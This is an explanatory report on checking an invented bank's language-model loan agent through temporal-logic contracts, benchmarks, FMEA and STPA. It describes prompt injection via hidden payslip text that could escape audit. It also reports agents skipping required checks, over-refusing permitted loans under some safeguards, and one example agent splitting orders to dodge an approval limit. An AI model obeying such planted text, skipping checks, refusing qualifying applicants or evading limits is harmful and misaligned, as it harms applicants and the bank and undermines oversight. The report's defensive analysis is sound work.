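Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, write such rules in a temporal logic, a notation for what must hold across a sequence of tool calls. Its main operators are G (always), F (eventually), X (at the next step) and U (until). With ¬ for "not" and ∨ for "or", the identity rule is:

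(¬approve U identity verified) ∨ G ¬approve

In words, the agent approves nothing until identity is verified, or it never approves anything. The second half is necessary because "until" requires identity to be verified eventually. Without it, correctly referring an impostor's application would count as a violation.

The same notation can express rules about what an agent has already done and how many times it has done it. For example, the loan agent must not approve or decline an application after a referral, and it must not run the identity check more than twice on one application. The second rule limits its ability to try different spellings of a name until one passes. Xiao and colleagues built four short sequences of calls that broke rules like these, although each call was legitimate by itself. A check that looked at one call at a time caught none of them, while a check that followed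 the whole sequence caught all four. The researchers designed the sequences to show this difference, so the result doesn't measure how often such failures occur.

Rules with "never" and rules with "eventually" need different treatment. Software can block an approval at the moment it would break a "never" rule. But no one can tell that an open case has broken the rule "an underwriter eventually decides every referral", because the underwriter might still decide it. The bank has to set a deadline for the decision and check for referrals that miss it.

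To find out whether any sequence of steps breaks a rule, engineers can use a model checker. This is a program that searches every path a described system could take. "Model" here means the description of the system and has nothing to do with the language model. An engineer might describe a loan application with six facts:

- identity is unchecked, verified or failed
- income is unchecked, verified or failed
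- the agent has or has not pulled the credit report
- the amount is small or large
- the ratio is not yet calculated, low or high
- the decision is none, approve, decline or refer

These allow at most 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 432 combinations. The model checker starts with a new application, applies each tool call that the description permits and records every combination it reaches. It then repeats this from each new combination until no more appear. It checks each one for an approval without a verified identity. The search ends because the number of combinations is finite. If it has found no violation by then, the description allows none.

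If the model checker finds a violation, it prints the path to it. Under the narrow reading of the original rule 1, it would print "pull credit report, verify income, calculate ratio, approve." A person reading the four rules could easily miss this path because she would assume the identity check comes first.

The engineer can run the search on two descriptions. In one, the agent obeys the procedure, and the search tests whether the procedure is sound. In the other, the agent may call any tool at any time, and only the surrounding software restrains it. The invented bank's tools would fail this second search because nothing in them prevents the agent from calling the approve tool first. If the bank changes the lending system to reject any approval without a successful identity check on file, the search finds no violation. The rule then holds even if the language model follows none of its instructions,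 so the second search is more valuable for rules that protect money. It still depends on an accurate description. If the real system can attach another person's identity check to the file and the engineer left this out, the search will not find the problem.

Software can also look for conflicts between rules. Xiao and colleagues' tool checks whether all the rules in a set could apply and hold at the same time. If not, it finds the smallest groups of rules that conflict. The result depends on how an engineer writes the rules. If she writes "the amount is over $10,000" as an assumption, meaning a circumstance in which rule 3 applies, the tool should find the conflict between the original rules 2 and 3. If she writes each rule as a single if-then statement, a small loan satisfies both, and the tool may report no conflict. For a procedure with four conditions, the decision table is simpler and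 harder to get wrong.

### Tracing the rules and signing them

The analyst next finds where each repaired rule exists in the agent. For the loan agent, the result might look like this:

| Rule | Instruction in the prompt | Limit in software outside the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identity | Run the identity check first; refer unless it returns a match | Credit report, approve and decline tools reject calls without a match on file |
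| 2. Amount | Refer amounts over $10,000 | Approve and decline tools reject amounts over $10,000 |
| 3. Income | Refer unless the income check returns a match | Approve and decline tools reject calls without a match on file |
| 4. Ratio | Approve at or below 40%, otherwise decline | Lending system recalculates the ratio and rejects a decision that does not fit it |

She should also trace each instruction in the prompt back to a rule. Suppose an engineer has added "avoid unnecessary referrals" to the prompt to keep the queue short. No rule supports this instruction, and it could lead the model to approve a borderline applicant whose income check returned nothing. The owner should either adopt it as a rule, with a definition of "unnecessary", or have it removed.

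The trace has to include each tool's code, because a tool's name can be misleading. Schabert and Peters found a barcode checker in a warehouse test whose code reported a match based on whether an order number was odd or even. An agent that followed the procedure faithfully got the wrong answer in 41% of cases. While preparing their other procedures, they found wrong tool names, tools that did not match their specifications, and faulty branching in four of those procedures. At the bank, the analyst would want to know which payroll months the income tool reads and what it returns when there are two employers.

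The head of personal lending then signs the table, the repaired rules and her answers to the analyst's questions, along with the version of the prompt and tools they apply to. She probably cannot read temporal logic or code. Xiao and colleagues have a language model draft each formula from plain text, and they translate it back into English for a person to review. This helps, but a fluent translation can hide a mistake in the formula, so it is safer to show her concrete cases too, such as "$12,000, identity and income verified, ratio 35%: refer". She can confirm all 16 in a few minutes. When someone changes a rule, an instruction or a tool, the bank repeats the check for the affected rows and asks her to sign again.

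### Testing agents on written procedures

Engineers can put the signed rules in the prompt, compile them into a program that guides the model, or enforce them outside the model. Most of the evidence about which approach works best comes from two similarly named sets of test tasks, SOPBench and SOP-Bench.

SOPBench began as *AgentOrca* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025), with 663 tasks in five settings, 153 of them at a bank. The researchers wrote every rule twice, in plain language for the agent and in code for the grader. They created tasks by switching conditions between met and unmet, much as in a decision table, so the agent must refuse some requests. The agent passes a task only if it breaks no rule, leaves the database in the correct state and makes the required checks first.

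GPT-4o passed 69% of the tasks, and the other six models tested in all five settings passed between 31% and 49%. The models did worse when the rules were more complex or when a user tried to persuade them to break the rules. These models are now old. The test now covers seven settings, and newer studies use it to compare ways of encoding a procedure.

SOP-Bench, from Amazon, covers longer business procedures. In the 2025 version, two agent designs completed an average of 27% and 48% of its 1,811 tasks. On the procedure closest to banking, which verifies business customers, they completed 19% and 36%. Three experts had rated the complexity of each procedure, but their ratings were almost unrelated to the agents' success. With only ten procedures, this result is not conclusive, but the head of personal lending should not assume that four short rules are easy for an agent because they look easy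 to her.

The current version of *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2026) has 2,411 tasks in twelve areas. With the same agent design, Claude 4 Opus completed 72.4% of them and the newer Claude 4.5 Sonnet 63.3%. A bank that replaces its model with a newer one therefore needs to test the procedure again. It is uncertain how closely the tasks resemble real work. The 2025 paper describes the procedures as synthetic and generated by a language model. The 2026 paper describes them as written by human experts and refined by AI, but the ten procedures that appear in both papers have the same lengths in each.

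### The procedure in the prompt

Putting the procedure in the prompt takes the least work, and the wording makes a large difference. Schabert and Peters rewrote SOP-Bench procedures with the keywords of internet standards, such as MUST for an absolute requirement and SHOULD for a recommendation. They also named the exact tool for each step and spelled out thresholds and unusual cases. The success rate of one model, DeepSeek V3.2, rose from 61% to 83%. Adding the keywords alone had almost no effect, so the improvement probably came from the added detail, which a decision table and a trace also provide.

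The clearer text also made the model more likely to work out the answer without running the checks. In the procedure for verifying business customers, between 31% and 49% of the correct answers from the four models tested came from runs that skipped the prescribed checks. At the invented bank, such an agent might approve a good applicant without verifying her income. The decision would be right, but the bank could not show why, and the agent might also approve an applicant who had lied about her income.

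### The procedure as a program that guides the model

In *Compile, Then Page*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) turned SOPBench's rules into a program. Each type of customer request has its own function, which calls a short routine for every condition. Each routine names the tool to use and requires the language model to return a verdict with evidence. Separate software tracks the model's place in the program and shows it only the current part, about 570 characters instead of about 10,000. The model still talks to the customer, calls the tools and interprets the results.

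Yu and colleagues tested this on 125 of SOPBench's bank tasks. The best combinations of model and agent design that the benchmark reports passed 82.4% of them. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Yu and colleagues got 70.4% when the prompt contained the official text, 86.4% when it contained the whole program as text, and 92.8% when the software fed in the program part by part. They had left out nine tasks that none of the benchmark's reported combinations passed, some because of faults in the test. Counting all nine as failures lowers the 92.8% to 86.6%.

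Almost all of the improvement was in refusals. The share of forbidden requests that the agent correctly refused rose from 68.6% to 93.0% and then to 100%. The last figure is based on 86 tasks, so the true error rate could plausibly be as high as about 4%. On the 39 requests that the agent should have carried out, the success rate hardly changed, and the best version still failed nine. A lender using that version would approve fewer bad applicants than before but would still turn away almost as many good ones.

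The method also depends heavily on the model. Qwen3.7-Plus passed 85.6% with the official text and gained nothing from the compiled text. GPT-4o-mini fell from 75.2% to 48.8% when the software fed it the program in parts, and it often kept checking after completing the request. The software records a skipped check but does not block the agent from proceeding. Yu and colleagues recommend hard limits for irreversible actions, so the loan agent would still need them on approvals. It would also still need a decision table, because the compiler starts from rules that are already machine-readable.

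Schabert and Peters tried a stricter variant, in which a server releases one step at a time and waits for the agent to report before releasing the next. Across 15,475 trials, agents became more likely to run the required tools. In the business-verification procedure, the share of correct answers for which the agent had skipped the checks fell from 31–49% to 0–8%. But accuracy fell by an average of 21.6 points in a video-classification procedure with many branches, where the agent needed to look ahead. The measure of compliance was also lenient, since an agent had to call only half of the expected tools to count as compliant. When Schabert and Peters required all the tools, two of the four models did slightly worse with the server than without it.

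### Rules enforced outside the model

Xiao and colleagues put the rules, which they call contracts, in software that inspects each tool call before it runs. If a call would break a contract, the software blocks it and returns the reason to the agent. They compared this approach with three alternatives on SOPBench, using the model Gemini 2.5 Flash and 40 tasks in each of seven settings.

| Approach | Bank: permitted tasks completed | Bank: forbidden tasks blocked | All seven settings: completed | All seven settings: blocked |
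|---|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure given | 70% | 65% | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 58% | 100% | 64% | 94% |
| Second language model judges each call | 42% | 100% | 24% | 98% |
| Contracts | 70% | 100% | 90% | 98% |

All three safeguards stopped every forbidden bank task, but they differed in how much permitted work they prevented. The judging model prevented the most, and the agent completed only 42% of permitted bank tasks and 15% of those in an online market. Putting the procedure in the agent's prompt also made it too cautious, especially when the procedure was long. When a task had ten or more conditions, the agent completed 18% of permitted requests. A lender using an agent this cautious would refuse or delay people who qualify.

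Contracts also seem to have prevented some legitimate work. On tasks with only one or two conditions, the agent completed 78% of permitted requests under contracts, 87% with the procedure in its prompt and 93% with no procedure. In healthcare, contracts reduced completed requests from 90% to 83%. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the agent giving up when it received a message that its call had been blocked, even though it was free to try another way. The loan agent needs an instruction for blocked calls, and "refer the case and include the message" would probably be enough.

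The bank results come from 40 tasks, so the 12-point gap between the prompt and the contracts is five tasks at most. Two of the three researchers are affiliated with Sponsio Labs, and the tool grew out of that company's software. In their appendix, they applied the contracts to 5,435 recorded runs in which agents had broken the rules. The contracts detected about 75% of these runs, and the researchers attributed the misses to rules missing from the set. Software can enforce only the rules that somebody has written, which is a reason to complete the decision table first.

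The main advantage of contracts is that they do not depend on the model following its instructions. When Xiao and colleagues switched to a weaker model, the agent with the procedure in its prompt blocked 45% of forbidden tasks, down from 94%. With contracts, it still blocked 98%, although it completed fewer of the permitted ones.

The loan agent needs a clear prompt to guide the model's next step and outside limits to prevent the worst results when the model does something else. All four repaired rules depend on tool results, so ordinary code could apply them without a language model. The bank might then use the model only to read documents and prepare referrals, where its flexibility is useful. This change would remove several ways the agent can fail, and the team should consider it before starting on the longer failure list.

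### What the check cannot show

A procedure can pass every part of this check and still be unlawful or unwise. For example, a rule to decline everyone from certain postcodes might be illegal discrimination, even though the table would have no gaps or conflicts and the trace would be perfect. The check also cannot show whether 40% is a sensible limit, which depends on how borrowers at 38% and 42% have repaid. The bank's lawyers would need to judge whether a refusal meets Regulation B.

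The table also doesn't test whether its conditions are well defined. In the earlier example of the misread bonus, the income check returned real payroll figures, so the condition "income verified" is met, case 9 applies and the agent approves the loan. Each rule has worked as written, yet the borrower may not be able to afford the loan. Contracts would not help, because Xiao and colleagues' software monitors tool calls and their results, which don't show whether a bonus should count as monthly income. Strict enforcement can even make a bad definition more harmful. Schabert and Peters warn that a poorly specified procedure, delivered step by step, produces consistent but wrong execution. Human underwriters might have disagreed about the bonus, which could have alerted someone to the problem.

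Finally, a model may not follow the prompt even when the prompt matches the rules. Yu and colleagues gave six models the same official text for the same bank tasks, and the models passed between 60.8% and 85.6% of them. The bank can find out how well its own model does only by running it.

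## Failure mode and effects analysis of each step

Once the written procedure gives one outcome for every case, the bank can use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to examine how the agent might fail to produce that outcome. A team records how each step could fail, why, what would happen next and what to do about it.

The US military published a procedure for FMEA in 1949, NASA used it in the Apollo programme, and Ford brought it into car making in the 1970s. Car makers and their suppliers have since developed many of the forms and scoring scales now in use. They make the same parts in large numbers, so they have years of records of what broke and how often. A new AI agent has no such records, which makes some of the scores much less reliable.

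### Running a session

A typical team has five to seven people. For the loan agent, it could include the head of personal lending, an underwriter, an engineer who wrote the agent's instructions, an engineer who works on the lending system, a fraud specialist and a lawyer who knows Regulation B. A seventh person, who did not help build the agent, leads the discussion and keeps the record. The validator can attend and object, but if she helps write the list, she will later be judging her own work.

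Manufacturers often invite their suppliers too. If the language model's supplier doesn't send anyone to a bank's meeting, the team should write down the questions it would have asked the supplier, such as how much notice the bank gets before the model changes.

The car industry's current method has seven stages, which the software company PTC lists as planning, structure analysis, functional analysis, failure analysis, risk analysis, optimisation and documentation. In the first three, the bank's team agrees on the agent's steps and what each one must achieve. A useful step has one action and one result that somebody can check. "Process the application" is too broad, while "verify income" is about right, because the team can say what figure that step should return.

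The loan agent's eight tools give eight steps. The team should split "decline" into choosing the outcome and writing the reasons, since either can be wrong when the other is right. It should also add a tenth step, which has no tool, for the model's choice of what to do next. Unlike a production line, where the layout fixes the order of work, the agent can skip a step, repeat it or take it out of order.

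For each step, the team fills in a worksheet with these columns:

- **Failure mode:** a short entry such as "income too high".
- **Cause:** why it happens. If a failure mode has several causes, each gets its own row, because each may need a different remedy.
- **Effect:** what follows for the customer and the bank.
- **Existing control:** only what is already in place. Controls that the bank plans to build belong under "action".
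- **Priority:** how urgently the bank should act.
- **Action:** the change the team wants.
- **Owner:** one named person who will make the change, with a date.

### Guide words for a tool call

If the leader just asks what could go wrong, people tend to mention failures they have seen before. Chemical engineers at the British company ICI dealt with this in the 1960s by developing the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. They took a quantity, such as the flow through a pipe, and combined it with a fixed list of guide words to get "no flow", "more flow", "less flow" and so on. For each combination, they asked what could cause it and whether it would matter.

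The same method works on an agent's tool calls. Suppose the approve tool takes an application number and an amount (an invented detail).

| Guide word | What the agent does | A possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| No | Closes the case as approved without calling the tool | The model writes "approved" in its summary and treats the task as finished |
| More | Approves the same loan twice | The first call times out after the payment has gone through, and the model tries again |
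| Less | Approves $10,000 on a $12,000 request | An instruction to limit referrals makes the smaller amount look like a solution |
| Other than | Approves a different application | The model copies the wrong number from a document |
| Early | Approves before the identity check finishes | The tool returns a provisional result |
| Late | Approves three weeks after pulling the credit report | The case waited during an outage, and the applicant has borrowed elsewhere since |

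Ten steps and six guide words give 60 prompts, which a team can cover in a day or two. Even combinations that sound meaningless can be useful. "Less identity check", for example, might lead someone to ask whether the tool ever returns a match on a surname alone.

"Other than" covers almost any error, so its value depends on which errors the team can imagine. A team that has never heard of applicants hiding instructions in a document will probably not think of it. Published catalogues of failures can help, but the team should read them after its own discussion, because people who start from a ready-made list tend to stay close to it.

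### What the published catalogues add

The Fintech Open Source Foundation (FINOS, 2026) lists 24 risks for financial firms in the third version of its AI Governance Framework. Of these, 11 are operational, 10 concern security and 3 are regulatory. Several examples involve lending. In one, a loan agent bypasses the required credit or income checks. In another, a system summarising a loan application invents a past bankruptcy, which leads to an unfair refusal.

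The framework also covers prompt injection, in which an attacker writes text that the model treats as an instruction. An applicant could use white text on a white payslip to tell the agent to record her income as verified. A person would see an ordinary payslip, but the agent might read and obey the hidden text. Other entries may not apply to the loan agent. If it keeps no memory between applications, the team can strike out the risk of an attacker corrupting its memory. The team should record why, because an engineer may add memory later.

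The framework rests mainly on the judgement of people in the industry. *AI Governance Framework v1 Released* (Eberhardt, 2025) credits the first version to a sub-group of a FINOS working group, which mapped it to seven outside references, including the EU AI Act. FINOS (2025) then added six pairs of agent risks and mitigations, which members and contributors from finance and AI infrastructure had developed together. The entries explain how a failure could happen, mostly through hypothetical scenarios, but do not estimate how often it happens. A bank can therefore use the framework to find candidate rows for the worksheet, but not to set the occurrence scores.

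A second catalogue comes from the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways in which groups of agents fail when a single organisation controls them all. Only one, cascading reliability failure, also applies to an agent working alone. It starts with an error that a person would be unlikely to make, because language models can do well on a hard task and badly on an easier one. In the paper's example, a forecasting agent analyses a market expertly but reads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K". Later steps use the wrong number, and the company orders materials for 105,000 units. The loan agent could similarly misread a figure on a payslip and carry the error into later steps.

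The other five need at least two agents:

- Agents misunderstand or ignore each other's messages.
- Agents that share a language model all make the same mistake.
- Agents repeat and reinforce one agent's error until it looks like a consensus.
- An agent acts on a wrong assumption about what another agent knows or will do.
- Agents with conflicting targets work against each other.

These become relevant if the bank adds a second agent to check the first, a step that can add risks as well as reduce them. The catalogue can also help identify failures of a single agent. To illustrate conflicting targets, Reid and colleagues imagine a purchasing agent that splits large orders into $9,999 pieces to avoid a $10,000 approval limit. The loan agent would act similarly if it approved $10,000 on a $12,000 request.

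Reid and colleagues drew the mechanisms from published research and invented the business examples themselves. They say their catalogue is not comprehensive, and they leave each organisation to assess severity. They concentrate on unreliable agents and largely set aside deceptive ones, because they judged in July 2025 that most organisations' risks came from agents that were not capable enough. A bank should check whether that is still true of the model it plans to use.

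The third catalogue is the most useful for the effect and control columns. Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026), in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, take six known threats to agents and connect each to legal duties and to controls. The threats are:

- prompt injection
- weak control over an agent's identity and permissions
- actions that nobody can trace afterwards
- misuse of tools
- data leaving the places where it may lawfully be
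- policy that nothing enforces at the moment the agent acts

A successful prompt injection is a security incident in an ordinary chatbot, but in lending it can also make the reasons in a refusal notice false, which breaches Regulation B even if nobody loses money.

They reduce these duties to five conditions that must hold in every case. Every action carries the same case number, the agent can use only the tools its task requires, it applies the policy currently in force, no raw documents or personal data reach the language model, and the bank can reconstruct the whole decision from the case number. They also list failures that the conditions don't prevent or detect. Restricting the agent's tools stops it from using a forbidden one, but the agent can still misuse a tool it needs. An audit can detect an injection that pushes the outcome away from the policy, but not one that produces an outcome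 the policy allows. If hidden text on a payslip raises an applicant's income to $5,000 and her ratio falls to 35%, the approval follows the policy and the audit doesn't detect the injection.

The threats come from earlier research, and the evidence that the controls work comes from the researchers' own account of one system. The system verified customers for a US consumer credit product. About 100 cases a day had each taken two to three days, and with the system roughly four in five were resolved the same day. The most consequential failures they found were mundane. The agent was applying an outdated policy, so it asked some customers for checks they no longer needed, and its logs could not be matched to individual cases. Internal audit found these problems, rather than simulated attacks. One deployment cannot show how common they are, but both deserve a row in the loan agent's worksheet.

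FINOS and Guda et al. cover many of the same security threats, but both draw on the same lists compiled by security specialists, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

### Three rows from the loan agent

The traditional way to set priorities is to score each row from 1 to 10 on three scales. Severity measures the harm, and occurrence measures how often the cause leads to the failure. Detection measures how likely the failure is to go unnoticed, so a 10 means the bank will almost certainly miss it. Multiplying the three scores gives the risk priority number (RPN), which ranges from 1 to 1,000.

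The table below shows three failures with invented details and scores. Each failure is a column so that the text fits, but in a real worksheet it would be a row.

| | Income from the wrong month | Approval before the identity check finishes | Decline notice with the wrong reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Payroll records list several months, and the model picks December, which includes overtime | The identity tool files a provisional match before its second data source has answered | The model adds "recent late payments", which it saw in the credit report but no rule considers |
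| Effect | The ratio is too low, and the customer may get a loan she cannot afford | The bank may lend to an impostor and leave the debt in someone else's name | The customer tries to fix the wrong problem, and the bank breaches Regulation B |
| Existing control | A reviewer compares pay dates in a weekly sample of cases | The lending system rejects approvals without a match on file | A reviewer reads a monthly sample of notices without the case files |
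| Severity | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| Occurrence | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Detection | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| RPN | 120 | 108 | 224 |
| Action | Make the income tool return only the latest full month | File a match only after every source has answered | Have the lending system write the reasons from the verified figures |
| Owner | Income tool engineer | Identity tool engineer | Head of personal lending |

The worksheet can reveal gaps in existing controls before anyone looks at the scores. A reviewer might otherwise have relied on the bank's hard limit on approvals without an identity match. Asking for a cause leads the team to the provisional match, which satisfies the limit although the check is incomplete. The lending system's recalculation of the ratio would not catch the wrong-month failure, because it would use the same December figure.

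Going by the RPNs, the team should fix the decline notices first, the income error second and the early approvals last. But early approval is the most severe of the three, and its RPN is the lowest mainly because the team gave it a 2 for occurrence. If one person persuades the team to change that to a 3, the RPN becomes 9 × 3 × 6 = 162, and early approval moves ahead of the income error. Before launch, the team has no evidence that could settle which rating is right.

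### Why multiplying the scores is unsound

The scores are ranks, so a severity of 9 is worse than a 6 but not necessarily one and a half times as bad. Multiplying the scores treats their ratios as meaningful, so the result can depend on how the team numbered its scale.

Suppose the bank had numbered its occurrence scale from 2 to 11 instead of from 1 to 10. Each occurrence score would go up by one, even though nobody's opinion of any failure had changed. The income error would get 6 × 6 × 4 = 144, early approval 9 × 3 × 6 = 162, and the decline notice 7 × 5 × 8 = 280. Early approval would move above the income error in the ranking.

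The size of a change in the RPN is misleading too. Suppose, using invented figures, that an occurrence score of 2 means one failure in 10,000 applications, a 3 means one in 2,000, and each failure loses the bank $8,000 on average. At 2,000 applications a month, moving from 2 to 3 raises the expected monthly loss fivefold, from $1,600 to $8,000, but raises the RPN by only half.

Very different failures can also get the same RPN. The Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), a North American trade body, and its German counterpart, the VDA, use an RPN of 80 to show that the product does not identify the combination of scores behind it (AIAG and VDA, 2019). Twenty-one combinations produce 80. An agent that very occasionally publishes every applicant's file might score 10 × 2 × 4, while one that misspells a street name in nearly every letter might score 2 × 10 × 4.

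Some teams set a threshold and act only on rows above it, which can tempt people to adjust the scores. With a threshold of 100, the team must act on the early approval, which has an RPN of 108. If a busy engineer persuades the others to lower its detection score from 6 to 5, the RPN falls to 90 and he no longer has to address it.

### Action priority

In their joint 2019 handbook, AIAG and VDA replaced the RPN with a table that assigns a high, medium or low action priority to each of the 1,000 possible combinations of ratings. They gave the most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. SAE International (2021), an engineering standards body, has since added action priority to its own FMEA standard.

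According to Bioprocess Online's *Is It Time To Say Goodbye To FMEA Risk Priority Number (RPN)*, the team must find a suitable action or improve the controls when the priority is high, and should do so when it is medium. *FMEA AP (Action Priority)*, a help page from the software vendor Relyence, adds that for a high priority the team can instead document why the current controls are acceptable. The handbook recommends that management review failures with a severity of 9 or 10 and a high or medium priority. The priorities describe how urgent it is to reduce a risk, so a low-priority risk is not necessarily small.

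The car industry's severity scale is about injured drivers and broken vehicles, so a bank needs its own. It could also write its own priority rules on the same principle. An invented set for the loan agent might be:

- Severity 9 or 10 is high, or medium if the occurrence score is 1.
- Severity 7 or 8 is high if occurrence is 4 or more or detection is 7 or more, and otherwise medium.
- Severity 6 or less is medium if occurrence is 5 or more, and otherwise low.

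Under these rules, early approval is rated high whether its occurrence score is 2 or 3, so the team has no reason to argue about the difference. The decline notice is also rated high, and the income error is rated medium. The rules don't require multiplying scores, and the head of personal lending can read them and disagree with them.

A one-point change in a score can still change a failure's priority. If the team lowers the occurrence score of the income error from 5 to 4, its priority drops from medium to low. Action priority makes the value judgements visible and keeps the most severe failures from being ranked low because the product of their scores is low, but it does not improve the scores themselves.

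### Scoring occurrence without a history

A car maker can base an occurrence score on warranty claims for a similar part, but the loan agent has never decided a real application, and experience with other agents may not carry over. Language models can give different outputs for the same input, as FINOS notes, and a supplier can change the model without telling its customers. Agents' abilities are also uneven, as Reid and colleagues describe, so an agent that handles complicated tax returns may still have trouble with a payslip.

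Even the first months of live use may not show which score is right. On the invented scale above, an agent with a true failure rate of one in 10,000 has about an 82% chance of processing a month's 2,000 applications without a failure. At one in 2,000, the chance is still about 37%. A month without failures is therefore only weak evidence that a score of 2 is more accurate than a 3.

The team can still use the occurrence column if it records where each score comes from. A 4 could come from a guess, a trial on 500 old cases or two years of underwriting errors, and these deserve different amounts of trust. A cautious team could give any guessed occurrence a 7 until it has evidence to lower it. The corrections to AIAG and VDA's *AIAG & VDA FMEA Handbook* (2020) allow something like this, since they let occurrence drop based on product validation, but a team that takes no action cannot lower the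 priority. If most rows start with a 7, severity and detection will largely decide the order, which seems reasonable when no one knows the frequencies.

Detection scores can be just as speculative. In the same corrections, a new and unproven test method gets a 7 for detection, even when the schedule leaves enough time to fix what it finds. By that standard, the 4 for the weekly check of pay dates looks too low. To test the score, the bank could put 20 files with the wrong month into the sample and count how many the reviewer catches.

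### Failures that combine

Each row of an FMEA traces one cause to its effect, assuming everything else works. Suppose an applicant earns $4,500 a month and has monthly debts of $2,000 (all figures are invented). Her debt-to-income ratio is 44.4%, so the agent should decline the loan. If it uses the wrong month's income, $4,800, the ratio becomes 41.7%, and it still declines. If the credit report instead omits a $150 debt, the ratio is 41.1%, and it declines again. A team looking at either row could reasonably conclude that an error of this size does no harm. If both errors happen, the ratio is 38.5%, and the agent approves the loan.

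Checking every combination is not practical. A worksheet with 60 rows has 1,770 possible pairs and 34,220 possible sets of three.

Failures that share a cause are harder still to see in a worksheet. Suppose the bank adds a second agent to check each income figure, and the team therefore lowers the detection score. If each agent misreads one payslip in 100 and their mistakes are unrelated, both will misread the same payslip about once in 10,000. But if both use the same language model, they may misread the same unusual payslips, and the true rate could be close to one in 100. A supplier's update to that model could also worsen the failures in dozens of rows on the same day, although the worksheet lists them as separate problems.

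The team can add a column for what each row depends on, such as the language model, the payroll data or the underwriters' time. Sorting by that column shows which controls would fail together. For the few worst losses, the team can also draw a fault tree, a diagram that starts from the loss and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. For a loan to an impostor, one branch might require both a provisional match and an approval within the next few seconds. A fault tree takes much longer to draw than a row takes to fill in, so the team would probably draw only three or four.

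Both remedies still start from something that fails. In the earlier example, the referral form has no field for the reason, but every step does what its row requires, so the bank needs a different method to find that failure.

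## Hazard analysis of the agent's decisions and feedback

The underwriter approved a $12,000 loan without learning that the identity check had failed, even though the form she received was complete and the agent had followed its rule. The team uses System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to look for this type of failure. They ask who or what controls the process, what commands each controller can give, and what each controller needs to know to give them safely.

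STPA grew out of the work of Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, who treats accidents as a result of inadequate control. Accidents can happen when parts break, but also when parts that work as specified interact. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of car ferries in Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. Although neither the cars nor the ferries had a fault, the device disabled every rental car parked on a moving ferry, and the ferries were blocked until tow trucks arrived.

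Safety devices can also interact to cause an accident. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) analyses the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. While operators were restarting a reactor, an unforeseen chemical reaction produced gas. An automatic system closed the discharge line to keep liquid out of the exhaust system. This also trapped the gas, and the pressure rose faster than the relief valves could release it, although every protective device had worked as designed.

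The handbook's four steps are to name the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, find the commands that could lead to a hazard, and work out why a controller might give them. For the loan agent, the team can start from the four repaired rules, three of which send cases to an underwriter.

### Losses and hazards

A loss is any outcome that the people affected find unacceptable. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, find losses by listing everyone an agent affects, writing down what each person values, and reversing it. Applicants value fair access to credit, for example, so losing that access is a loss. The invented bank's list might be:

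- L1: A customer owes a debt that she cannot afford or did not agree to.
- L2: An applicant who qualifies does not get credit.
- L3: The bank loses more money than it agreed to risk.
- L4: The bank breaks lending law.

Next come the hazards, with the losses each could lead to in brackets:

- H1: A customer's name is on a loan she did not agree to. [L1, L3]
- H2: A customer has a loan whose payments she cannot afford. [L1, L3]
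- H3: The bank has refused someone who meets its criteria, or has given a false reason for a refusal. [L2, L4]
- H4: An applicant has waited more than 30 days for a decision on a completed application. [L2, L4]
- H5: The bank is lending under rules that produce more defaults than its board accepts. [L1, L3]

This list should not include "the agent misreads a payslip", because that is a cause. Leveson and Thomas advise leaving causes out at this stage, since naming a few makes it easy to overlook the others. The list should also leave out "the bank has money out on loan", which could lead to a loss but is unavoidable for a lender, just as having aircraft in the air is for an airline.

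Stating the opposite of a hazard gives a constraint, such as "no customer's name may be on a loan she did not agree to". Under the handbook's method, the team also states what must happen if the hazard occurs anyway. For H1, the bank must find out and stop collecting from the wrong person. The loan agent has no tool for reversing a decision, so the team has to find an employee who can reverse it and check how she would hear about the case.

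### The control structure

A control structure shows who can command whom and what feedback comes back. Engineers usually draw it as a diagram with the highest authority at the top, but a table works for a system this small. The reports and their timing are invented.

| Controller | Commands it can give | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Board | Sets the acceptable level of losses; approves the agent's authority | A quarterly report on lending and losses |
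| Head of personal lending, who owns the credit policy | Sets the agent's rules | Weekly counts of approvals, refusals and referrals |
| Underwriter | Approves or declines referred applications; asks for more documents | The referral form, the agent's summary and the uploaded documents |
| Agent | Calls its eight tools | Tool results and error messages |
| Tools and lending system | Reject forbidden calls, issue contracts, pay out, send notices | Confirmation of each payment and notice |
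| Customer account | None, since this is what the others control | Payments from the customer; the account passes missed payments to the collections department |

The recipient of a command in the table might not obey it. Leveson and Thomas warn against assuming obedience even in aircraft, and the warning applies strongly to a language model, which may not follow its prompt. The lending system needs its own row because it can reject the agent's requests. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), which applies STPA to a language-model tool for writing hazard analyses, similarly treats the model, the software that validates its output and the engineer on call as separate controllers.

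The table shows a gap in feedback. Missed payments reach the collections department, but the head of personal lending, who sets the rules, does not see them. Suppose a change to the rules on 1 January leads the agent to approve people who cannot repay. Their first payments are due on 1 February, and the bank records a default when a payment is 90 days late. The quarterly report to the board in April therefore shows no problem, and by the time the first default appears on 2 May, the agent has decided 8,000 applications under the new rules.

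The board can approve the agent's authority, but the table also lacks a command for anyone to withdraw it. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) found the same imbalance in AI developers' published safety frameworks, which named someone who could widen a system's deployment but nobody who could narrow it. Those companies may have such a person without naming them in the frameworks, but a bank can easily check whether it has one.

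The handbook's method for finding missing feedback starts from each controller's responsibilities. The team writes down what the controller must know to carry out each one, then where that information comes from. The underwriter has to resolve whatever made the agent refer a case, so she must know which of the three referral rules applied, but nothing in her row provides that information. The team can thus find the missing field on the referral form without first imagining the $12,000 loan to an impostor.

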